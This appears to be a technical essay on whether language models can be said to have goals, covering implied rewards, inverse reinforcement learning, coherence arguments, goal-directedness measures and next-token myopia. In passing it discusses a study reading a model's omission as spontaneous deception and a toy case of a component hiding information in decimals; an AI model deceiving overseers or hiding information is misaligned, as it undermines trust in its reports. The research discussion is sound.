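Rewards that share a best policy can look very different. In the two-token example with $\beta = 1$ and a random reference model, the best policy starts with `a` 65.0% of the time and follows `a` with `b` 73.1% of the time. The table compares the developer's reward with the reward the formula gives for this policy.

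| Token | Developer's reward | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| a as the first token | 0 | 0.263 |
| b as the first token | 0 | −0.357 |
| b after a | 1 | 0.380 |
| a after a | 0 | −0.620 |
| Either token after b | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, `ab` receives exactly 1 more than any other string. But the implied reward credits the opening `a` immediately, so an agent that considered only the next reward would open with `a` 65.0% of the time. Under the developer's reward, only an agent that looked ahead would do so. The probabilities therefore fit a far-sighted agent and a completely myopic one equally well.

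### A model that produces b 90% of the time

Suppose a response is a single token. The reference model produces a and b equally often, and another model produces b 90% of the time and a 10% of the time. The implied reward for b is $\beta \log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588\beta$, and for a it is $\beta \log(0.1/0.5) = -1.609\beta$. Multiplying each reference probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$ recovers the second model's probabilities, since $0.5e^{0.588}$ is 0.9 and $0.5e^{-1.609}$ is 0.1.

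We have learned nothing about the model beyond the two probabilities we started with. The minus sign doesn't indicate an aversion to a, because rewards of $2.197\beta$ for b and 0 for a have the same best policy. The size of the gap doesn't indicate how strong the preference is either, because it depends on the $\beta$ the observer chooses. The gap is 2.197 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.022 if $\beta$ is 0.01, but the text is the same in both cases because the penalty shrinks along with the preference.

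Even which of the two tokens has the higher implied reward depends on the reference model. If the reference model produces b 90% of the time, both implied rewards are zero. If it produces b 99% of the time, the implied reward is $-0.095\beta$ for b and $2.303\beta$ for a, so a has the higher reward even though the model being analysed produces b 90% of the time. When a developer has trained the model from a known reference with a known $\beta$, that reference and $\beta$ are a natural choice, but the implied reward then describes how training changed the probabilities. A model fresh from pretraining has no such reference.

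The implied reward doesn't help with prediction either. To compute it for a new prompt, we need the model's probabilities on that prompt, which are what we want to predict.

### Whole responses and longer runs

The same construction works when the action is a whole response. Divide the response's probability under the model by its probability under the reference model, set the score $R(x,y)$ to $\beta$ times the logarithm of that ratio, and put it into the formula for the best response policy. The exponential turns $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ into $\pi(y \mid x)$. These probabilities already add up to 1, so $Z(x) = 1$ and the best policy is the model we began with.

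The same result holds when a model interacts with an environment over many turns. We can reward each response with the log ratio of its probability given everything that came before. The best penalised return from the next turn onward is then always zero, whatever the environment sends back, so every policy is optimal for its own implied reward.

The claim that a language model is optimal for some reward is empty because the reward can depend on any detail of the model's own output, whatever the size of the action. If we restrict the reward, a claim about it can be false. For example, if the reward in the two-token model can depend only on the second token, ab and bb get the same reward. With a random reference model, the best policy then produces them equally often, so a model that produces ab 47.5% of the time and bb 17.5% of the time isn't optimal for any such reward. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*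 (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a related restriction, under which a system has zero goal-directedness toward anything it can't affect.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Researchers met this problem long before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward from observed behaviour, for instance to teach a robot a skill by demonstration. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified degeneracy as a key difficulty, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same observed policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls some of these rewards silly, such as the reward that is zero everywhere. The penalty in language model training removes that solution, since with zero reward only the reference model is optimal, but the reward can still be shaped without changing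 the optimal policy.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That gives a usable answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the researcher, not the behaviour.

Another remedy is to watch the agent under different transition rules. A driver who takes a detour when a road closes reveals more about the destination than one who drives the usual route every day. Nobody can vary the transition rules within a single response, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. An experimenter can still change the prompt, or change what a tool returns during a longer run.

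Both remedies assume that the agent is good at achieving its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

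Without assumptions about the planner, any reward fits any policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always gives out that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann list three degenerate explanations that fit every deterministic policy. Applied to a model that always produces ab, they are:

- The model is indifferent. Its reward is zero everywhere, and its planner gives out "produce ab" whatever the reward is.
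- The model is greedy. Each token that it actually produces earns 1, every other token earns 0, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- The model is perfectly self-defeating. Each token that it produces earns −1, every other token earns 0, and the planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

The greedy explanation is close to the log-ratio reward, except that its planner always takes the best option instead of choosing with some randomness.

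Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out these degenerate ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any reward and planner that together yield the policy contain enough information to compute it, so they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate explanations add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are among the simplest available. An explanation that people would find reasonable, with real preferences and recognisable biases, is likely to be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation of about the same length with the opposite goal. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favours any explanation they like.

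They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. It is much less clear whether the same assumptions suit a language model. If a model writes a wrong answer, we can read the answer as a failed attempt at the right one or as a successful imitation of the mistakes in its training text, and the two readings imply different goals.

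### The dispute over coherence arguments

A similar argument in AI safety concerns utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent prefers it. Coherence arguments hold that an agent exposes itself to avoidable losses unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. For example, an agent might pay a cent to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea. It would then have the drink it started with and three cents less. A very capable AI would presumably avoid such losses, so some people concluded that it would maximise expected utility and pursue a goal in a dangerous way.

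Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects to the last step. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives an action 1 if the policy would choose it after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises this utility. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function defined this way, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with A. Nobody can exploit either of them, and neither seems to have a goal. Shah therefore calls expected utility maximisation a "vacuous constraint" on behaviour.

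The construction needs a small change for agents that control how long a run lasts, as language models do. If every matching token earns a reward of 1, a model whose policy is to stop after two tokens could earn more by departing from the policy once and writing a long text. Giving no reward after the first departure removes that incentive.

Shah grants that utility theory rules out more behavior when the outcomes are snapshots of the world instead of complete histories. A snapshot leaves out how the agent got there, so a preference for circular walks can't explain why the agent walks in a circle. Within a single response, this distinction doesn't apply to a language model, because the state is the prompt plus every token the model has written. A reward that depends only on the state can therefore depend on everything the model did.

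Defenders of coherence arguments have mostly accepted the construction but disputed its importance. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it overlooks how much a utility function can simplify a description of behavior. Describing the twitching robot with a utility function takes longer than saying "it twitches" and predicts nothing more. But "it plays to win" is a short description of a chess program that predicts its moves even in positions nobody has seen before.

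This is a sensible test for an observer with limited knowledge, but the implied reward of a language model fails it, because writing that reward down takes as much information as writing down the model's probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also limits the test, because a goal and a planner that together produce a policy are a program for that policy, and so can't be much shorter than its shortest description. "It plays to win" can therefore be a simpler description than a list of moves, but not much simpler than the shortest program that plays the same moves.

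Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence still pushes AI systems toward it. This seems plausible for a system that already has some preferences about outcomes, because it then loses something by going in circles. The twitching robot loses nothing by twitching, so it is hard to see what would push it.

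Another defence is that reinforcement learning that scores later outcomes will penalise a policy for wasting steps, so the policies that survive training should look as if they rank outcomes. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a 2026 essay that sides with Shah, says the real disagreement is whether agents that care about the state of the world are easier to train and more competitive than agents that also care about how they act. The essay suggests that constrained agents may be practical. Its example is a trading program whose utility function rewards copying a profit-maximising trader when the trade is legal and making no trade when it isn't. A utility function over actions can be a good specification when a developer writes it beforehand, even though it explains nothing when an observer infers it from finished behaviour.

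Other critics think the coherence argument fails at an earlier step. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy worse than an available alternative. Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that a formal model of how an AI makes decisions may sometimes matter less than what goals, if any, the AI is likely to develop. For language models, the question about goals seems the better one. Shah's construction shows that "this model maximises something" does not imply "this model has a goal", but he never claimed that AI systems will lack goals. He expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, and he leaves open whether people will build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

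### Uses in training and search

Since any set of probabilities has an implied reward, developers can adjust a model until its implied reward agrees with people's choices, with no separate model to predict those choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by comparing two responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. It adds up the log ratios of the tokens in each response and raises the preferred response's total relative to the other's. The value of the prompt is unknown, but it is the same for both responses, so it cancels.

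Although people compare whole responses, the trained model's log ratios can show which tokens matter. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts and examined its log ratios on posts from the test set. One post described a job offer of $38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary of that post to mention an offer of $250,000 and a management position. The implied rewards changed mainly at the tokens with these errors. A few such examples don't establish how reliably the method finds mistakes.

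The correspondence also simplifies search. Some systems improve a response by exploring several continuations and scoring them with a separate network that predicts returns. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for the best penalised policy, this amounts to looking for the most probable continuation. They tested this with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial responses in parallel. Keeping five partial responses raised by 10 to 15% the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-preferred one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the rate fell.

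None of these uses requires the model to represent the implied reward or aim at it, and DPO shows how misleading it can be to treat that reward as a desire. Averaged over the reference model's choices, the implied reward is negative unless the two models are identical; in the example with b at 90%, the average is $-0.511\beta$. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses before they apply DPO. The implied reward of those responses then tends to fall during DPO training, even as their lead over the rejected ones grows. If the implied reward were a desire, this fall would mean that the model was coming to dislike the responses it was learning to favour.

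## What makes a claim about a model's goal testable

To be useful, a claim about a model's goal must make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The reward implied by a model's probabilities fits them perfectly but predicts nothing beyond them. Researchers have proposed several ways to test claims about goals, and all of them work better when the model's output has effects outside the text.

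### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who judged goals by their usefulness in explanations, distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. The design stance relies on what the system's maker built it to do. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the intentional stance is a practical strategy that assumes nothing about the system's real nature.

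*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing program. Physics predicts the path of a thrown stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For a thermostat, "it turns the heater on when the room is cold" and "it wants the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

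The network simply maps a board position to a move, much as a language model maps a text to its next token. So a system can have a goal in Dennett's sense without explicitly looking ahead.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it optimises a given utility function.

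In one example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right, each equally often. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. A perfectly rational mouse would never go the wrong way, so the hypothesis that this mouse is perfectly rational gives zero probability to what it does 20% of the time.

MEG therefore allows for every level of competence. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, the comparison is with the most random policy that achieves it, because that policy adds the fewest assumptions. For a single choice $d$ in situation $s$, these soft-optimal policies have the form

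$$\pi_k(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{k\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{k\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

where $U$ is the utility and $k$ is the rationality parameter. At $k = 0$ the policy is random, and as $k$ grows it approaches perfect optimisation. In the training formulas, $1/\beta$ plays the same role when the reference model is random.

For the mouse, the probability of going toward the cheese is $e^k/(e^k + e^{-k})$. The policy that predicts the mouse best has $k = \log 2$, which makes this probability 0.8. It gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ for a coin flip. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always found the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

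For a series of decisions, the definition is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_k\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_k(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{N_t}\right)\right]$$

where $N_t$ is the number of options at step $t$. The soft Bellman equations supply the value of each option, now including what can happen later.

Doubling the utility halves the best $k$, so the score doesn't depend on the utility's units. The behaviour determines $k$, so the observer can't choose it freely, as they can the $\beta$ of an implied reward. But $k$ can be negative, so a mouse that always runs from the cheese also scores 0.69. MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, whether they are good or bad for it.

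MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal area while wind pushes it toward a cliff. Optimal policies scored 37.8 when the goal area was one square and 16.8 when it was three, though the score rose slightly to 18.9 with four. An easier goal gives weaker evidence because more policies do well at it. When the researchers searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the goal the researchers had set.

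### Tokens and responses get the same score

MEG is the same whether the action is a token or a whole response, as long as nothing intervenes between tokens. At its penalised optimum, the two-token model writes ab 47.5% of the time and each of the other three strings 17.5% of the time. This is the soft-optimal policy for a reward of 1 on ab with $k = 1$. With whole strings as actions, the model's average log-probability is −1.268, and a random guess has a log-probability of $\log(1/4) = -1.386$, so the model's MEG is the difference, 0.118.

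When each token is treated as an action, the first token contributes 0.046. The second contributes 0.111 if the first is *a* and nothing if it is *b*. The first token is *a* 65% of the time, so the second adds 0.072 on average, and the total is again 0.118.

The match holds in general because both framings allow the same policies and give each policy the same expected reward. By the chain rule, the entropy of a response is the sum of the expected entropies of its tokens, so the most random policy at each level of reward is also the same. If responses vary in length, the observer has to use the same baseline in both framings, because picking each token at random makes a particular short response more likely than a particular long one, while picking a whole response at random makes them equally likely.

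Scores based on text alone can still mislead. A model that perfectly imitates a collection of strings, half of them ab and half ba, has a MEG toward ab of 0.144. This is higher than the 0.118 of the model trained to produce ab, because the imitator writes ab slightly more often. If we replaced the random baseline with the imitator's own probabilities, its score would fall to zero. That baseline suits a study of what later training added, but it would hide any goal the model had already acquired in pretraining.

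If the observer can choose any utility function over the text, the choices include the implied reward. MEG then equals the logarithm of the number of possible responses minus the entropy of the model's output, so it measures only how predictable the text is. A developer could push nearly any model to the maximum score by setting its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable token. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very insightful.

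### What a model can affect

Two theorems about MEG help separate the framings. One shows that MEG is zero for anything the system cannot affect. If every policy earns the same expected utility, the most random policy that earns it chooses actions uniformly at random, so it predicts the system's actions no better than chance.

In the response-as-action framing, the next prompt comes from a dataset whatever the model writes, so the model's MEG toward the next prompt is zero. This result depends on the setup and doesn't carry over to other uses of the same model. In a conversation, a response influences what the user writes next, so the score could be positive.

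The other theorem concerns pseudo-terminal goals, which are means that look like ends. If a system's decisions can affect an outcome $T$ only through intermediate variables $S$, and the observer allows any utility function over $S$ and over $T$, then the system's MEG toward $S$ is at least as high as its MEG toward $T$. The proof assigns each value of $S$ the average utility of the outcomes that follow it. Every policy then earns the same expected utility from $S$ as from $T$, so any prediction based on $T$ can also be made from $S$.

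A chatbot affects its users only through its text. So if we count the prompt as part of the text, the chatbot's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) toward the text is at least as high as its MEG toward anything the text brings about. We'd expect a model with goals in the world to score high for text, but a model without such goals can score equally high.

The theorem has a similar consequence for the horizon. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent directed at next week must also be directed at tomorrow. In a forty-turn run, an aim about the final result should already have left traces in the environment after the first few turns. But we can't infer from those traces how far ahead the model was aiming, because an agent that cared only about the early state could leave the same ones.

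### Outcomes outside the text

An environment supplies outcomes that are not just descriptions of the model's output. Suppose two models both write *a* and then receive a message. The message is usually blank, which means the rewarded string is *ab*, but sometimes it changes the rewarded string to *aa*. One model always writes *b* next, while the other follows the message. The table gives the MEG of the choice of second letter for two versions of the environment.

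| Model | Measured toward | Target changes 1 time in 10 | Target changes 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes b | The token b | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always writes b | The reward | 0.37 | 0 |
| Follows the message | The token b | 0.37 | 0 |
| Follows the message | The reward | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the target changes half the time, the claim that the model aims at the reward fails completely for the first model and gets the highest possible score for the second. If text had been the only target, the observer could have used the message and the token together to find a perfect utility function for either model.

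The middle column also shows a weakness of MEG. The first model follows a fixed habit, yet it scores 0.37 toward the reward because the habit usually leads to the reward. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends on the situations in which the observer measures it. They suggest that changing the environment may separate true goals from goals that happen to fit.

A claim about a model's goal can be testable even without a long episode. When a model writes a program in a single response, the program either passes its tests or fails them. The claim that the model aims to pass the tests can be wrong, and it is much less specific than the claim that the model aims to write exactly that text, because many different programs would pass. Episodes with an environment offer more such outcomes, and chances to change them partway through.

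### Beliefs as an escape route

Someone could still insist that the model that always writes b wants the reward but thinks the messages are lies. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that an explanation of this kind exists for any deterministic behaviour, because the behaviour is uniquely optimal for some combination of a goal and a believed environment. In their construction, the agent believes that it will lose all chance of success as soon as it deviates from its actual behaviour.

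They doubt that such an explanation would ever be fruitful, but their framework cannot rank it below a sensible one. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) is stricter. It checks whether a system's internal states can serve as beliefs about hidden parts of a problem, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. Even so, McGregor and colleagues point out that there is rarely only one way to treat a system as an agent.

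Claims about goals are harder to test in language models than in animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two lets us predict the third. Researchers who study animals can usually assume drives such as hunger and fear, then infer beliefs from actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. Its apparent beliefs also change with the prompt, and it may respond to a described situation by playing a role.

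Smith and colleagues add that a conversation offers no firm distinction between what a model does and what it says. When a person's actions contradict their words, we usually trust the actions. If a chatbot contradicts itself, both statements are text, and it isn't obvious which one to believe. They suggest that software agents may give clearer evidence, because their actions can conflict with what they write.

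### Would the policy adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

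In their example, a mouse stands on ice with a square on either side. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse should choose right. If the experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left and the mouse learns of this, it should choose left. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose.

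A further experiment distinguishes ends from means. The experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

We could apply the same test to a software agent that has been deleting files to free disk space. Suppose the agent learns from a tool message that deleted files now go to an archive on the same disk. If it is trying to free space, it should look for another method, whereas an agent with a habit of deleting files would carry on. In a single response, there is no comparable rule to change.

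The test is fair only if the agent learns about the change, and how it learns determines what we are testing. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, because it stays fixed after training, while the training process is one, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. A language model's parameters are also fixed after training, but the model can respond to information in its prompt. We therefore test the model if we announce the change in the prompt, and the training process if we retrain the model.

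This distinction matters for goals that nobody intended. One proposal is to reward recommendation systems for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that they have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that the incentive can return if developers fit the user model to past data. A change in how recommendations influence people then changes the predictions, which in turn changes the policy.

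Describing a system by its smallest steps can also hide an aim that is obvious at a larger scale. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses whatever action the critic rates highest, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. A diagram in which only the critic is an agent implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world, which Kenton and colleagues call incorrect. An accurate detailed diagram has two agents, and a coarser one combines them into a single agent with an incentive to influence the world.

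MacDermott and colleagues object that the adaptation test depends on which variables the observer labels as mechanisms, the rules by which the world works. If the observer treats the message in the two-model example as a change in those rules, the model that follows it adapts its policy. But if the observer treats the message as just something the model reads, the same model has one fixed policy that covers both messages. The test also gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes that agents respond optimally, so an agent too weak to work out a new plan would fail it despite having a goal.

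### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare device explanations, which map inputs to outputs, with agent explanations, in which the system pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. They start with equal odds and use Bayes' rule to update on the observed behaviour. Their test system moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. The table lists the negative log-likelihood of each path, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

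| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |

A difference of 6.9, as for the straight path, means odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. In the last row, the result depends on allowing the agent to change its goal along the way. Without that option, the agent's score is 92.1 and the device explanation is strongly favoured. For a language model whose apparent aims shift during a conversation, the result could likewise depend on whether the observer allows changes of goal.

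Kenton and colleagues return to the rock example because this method considers only what a system actually does, so an observer could mistake a lucky fit for a goal. If the prior favors shorter programs, an agent explanation also can't beat a device explanation by much, because a device program can contain the same planner and goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a prior that also takes computing time into account. They say the result depends on the observer's assumptions.

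### The objection that goals are in the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

The main argument is that any goal an observer describes with a list of conditions has a more specific rival with one more condition. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or something yellow, and it may want to eat now or to secure a later meal. In CliffWorld, a real case, a narrower goal predicted the agent's path better than the intended goal did.

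Rival goals would usually lead to different behaviour in some situation. An experimenter can test for this by replacing the cheese with something else that is yellow, or by delaying access to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses such controlled changes, along with tests of the model's internal representations. Some ambiguity will remain, as it does with people. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who believes they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but we can still predict that they won't find it at the office.

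Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two cases that they think break MEG. If there is no cheese, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement is as good as any other strategy. They argue that every behaviour then counts as equally goal-directed. This is true, but every behaviour scores zero in both cases because all policies earn the same utility, so neither case provides evidence of a goal. An observer who measured the mouse's position instead might get a positive score, but would be making a different claim.

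The argument from multiple agents is stronger. When two mice compete for cheese, the best move for each depends on how the other reasons, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A related problem is that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* merges a human and a robot into one agent if they share a utility function. An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by fixing the other agents' behaviour and treating them as part of the environment. That works for a simulated user, but real users and other models that are still learning adapt to the model being tested.

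Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would be enough to confirm a claim about its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because researchers usually look for goals in a network's activations, not its weights. Their argument that different mechanisms can implement the same goal applies more widely, so it is a reason not to expect a probe that works on one model to work on another.

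Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score doesn't reveal a property that the system has independently of how we describe it. Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency, but also suggest that observers could choose between frames by how well each frame predicts or explains behaviour. Choosing a frame defines the question without deciding the answer. Once we fix the mouse's options, the cheese and the random baseline, anyone who does the calculation gets 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

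Studies of AI behaviour don't always meet that standard. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which a model was told to write positive comments about a company's research and later didn't mention the request. The researchers who ran the test interpreted this as spontaneous deception. But the model might have left out the request because nothing in the context made it relevant, and both explanations predict the same omission. To tell them apart, researchers would need a situation in which only a deceptive model had a reason not to mention the request.

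### Conditions for a goal claim

A claim that a language model has a particular goal is testable if it meets these conditions:

- It names an outcome beyond the exact wording of the output, such as a program passing its tests, that different outputs can bring about or prevent.
- The model's output can affect that outcome in the setting where the observer tests the claim.
- It specifies the system, which could be the model with fixed parameters, the model together with its prompt and tools, or the training process.
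- It states in advance what the model knows and can do, so that nobody can explain away a failed prediction by adding a false belief or a lack of skill.
- It says how far ahead the outcome lies and in which situations the prediction should hold.
- It names a rival explanation, such as habit or imitation, and a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

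## What next-token training rewards

Next-token training rewards a language model for more than accuracy on the next token, and a trained model need not aim at whatever its training rewarded. People sometimes overlook both points and conclude from a model's pretraining on next-token prediction that it cares only about the next token.

The name "next-token training" is a little misleading because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole text. A model that predicted every next token as well as possible would therefore also give the best possible probabilities to sentences and chapters.

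### Three kinds of short-sightedness

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 forum post, separates three properties that people call myopia:

- Cognitive myopia: the model doesn't think about the future at all.
- Value myopia: the model gives weight only to the accuracy of its next prediction.
- Consequence-blindness: the model chooses an output without regard to the effects that the output itself will have.

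A model can benefit from thinking about the future even if it is scored only on predicting the next token, so pretraining doesn't reward cognitive myopia. For example, working out how the opponent could reply helps a model predict the next move in a game between strong chess players.

The post argues that pretraining doesn't reward value myopia either, because of how the network passes information between positions. But pretraining on human text does reward consequence-blindness, since people wrote the text beforehand and the model's predictions can't change it.

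A two-token example shows the effect of fixed text. Suppose half the strings in a collection start with a and half with b. After a, the next token is always b, while after b, a and b are equally likely. A perfect predictor opens with each token half the time. Its loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token, averages 0.693 on the first token and 0.347 on the second.

Now suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to an opening a. The second token becomes much easier to predict in text the model writes itself, with an average loss of 0.069. But half the training strings still start with b, so the average loss across the training strings stays at 0.347 for the second token and rises to 1.204 for the first. Training therefore pushes the probability of a back to 0.5.

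### How later tokens shape earlier computation

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer computes a hidden state, a list of numbers, at every position in the text. Attention lets later positions use information from the hidden states of earlier ones. If the prediction at position 20 uses information from position 5, the loss at position 20 also affects how training adjusts the computation at position 5.

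Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, into two parts. Apart from a constant factor, the contribution of position $i$ is

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j}_{\text{state}}$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at position $i$. The prediction part improves the guess about the next token. The state part improves the information that later positions will read.

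These two jobs can compete for space in the same hidden state. To test this, Monea and colleagues gave each job its own stream of computation in models with 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The loss fell at every size, by 0.042 in the smallest model and 0.068 in the largest. Some of this gain came from the extra computation, since a control model that had the same extra step but didn't separate the jobs closed much of the gap. The remaining difference, about 0.02 at every size, is better evidence of competition than the full gain.

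Developers train the model with teacher forcing, which means they give it the true text up to each position, whatever it predicted before. Its own predictions therefore don't affect the input at later positions. The loss at position 20 can still train the network to compute something more useful for later predictions at position 5, even if the prediction there gets somewhat worse. But it doesn't train the model to predict a different token at position 5 to make the text easier to continue.

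### A model in three parts

In the comments on the forum post, Caspar Oesterheld makes the same point with a toy model that has no attention. Each training example consists of an input $x$ and two outputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The model has three components:

1. $f$ reads $x$ and produces an internal summary.
2. $g_1$ uses the summary to predict $z_1$.
3. $g_2$ uses the summary and the true $z_1$ to predict $z_2$.

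Errors on $z_1$ adjust $f$ and $g_1$, while errors on $z_2$ adjust $f$ and $g_2$.

Suppose $z_1$ is the Fibonacci number at place $x$ and $z_2$ is the next one. For $x = 10$, these are 55 and 89. If $g_1$ can compute Fibonacci numbers but $g_2$ is too small to do so, $g_1$ could help $g_2$ by answering 55.0000000000034, which hides the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals. Then $g_2$ would only have to add 55 and 34 to get 89.

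Training doesn't reward this trick, because $g_2$ receives the true 55, without the extra decimals. Even if $g_2$ did receive them, its errors wouldn't be used to adjust $g_1$. The decimals only make $g_1$'s answer slightly wrong, so training would remove them.

The shared component $f$ is different because both errors adjust it. If its capacity is limited, it may lose some accuracy on $z_1$ to gain more on $z_2$, so it is not value-myopic. It is still consequence-blind, because the prediction of $z_1$ doesn't affect the prediction of $z_2$ during training. Oesterheld points out that this depends on the setup. If $g_2$ received the prediction of $g_1$ instead of the true $z_1$, training could push $f$ to influence that prediction in order to improve the prediction of $z_2$.

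A transformer has no such clean division into components, but the same distinction applies, because during training later positions use its internal information and not its predicted tokens. A network has to sacrifice present accuracy only if it lacks the capacity both to predict the current token well and to compute information for later positions.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training can reward models for preparing for later tokens, but we can't infer from this how much they prepare. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a hidden state might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes information because it is likely to help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. With breadcrumbs, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to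 help with later ones.

To separate these explanations, they trained "myopic" models, in which each position can read the hidden states at earlier positions but its loss can't adjust them. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one.

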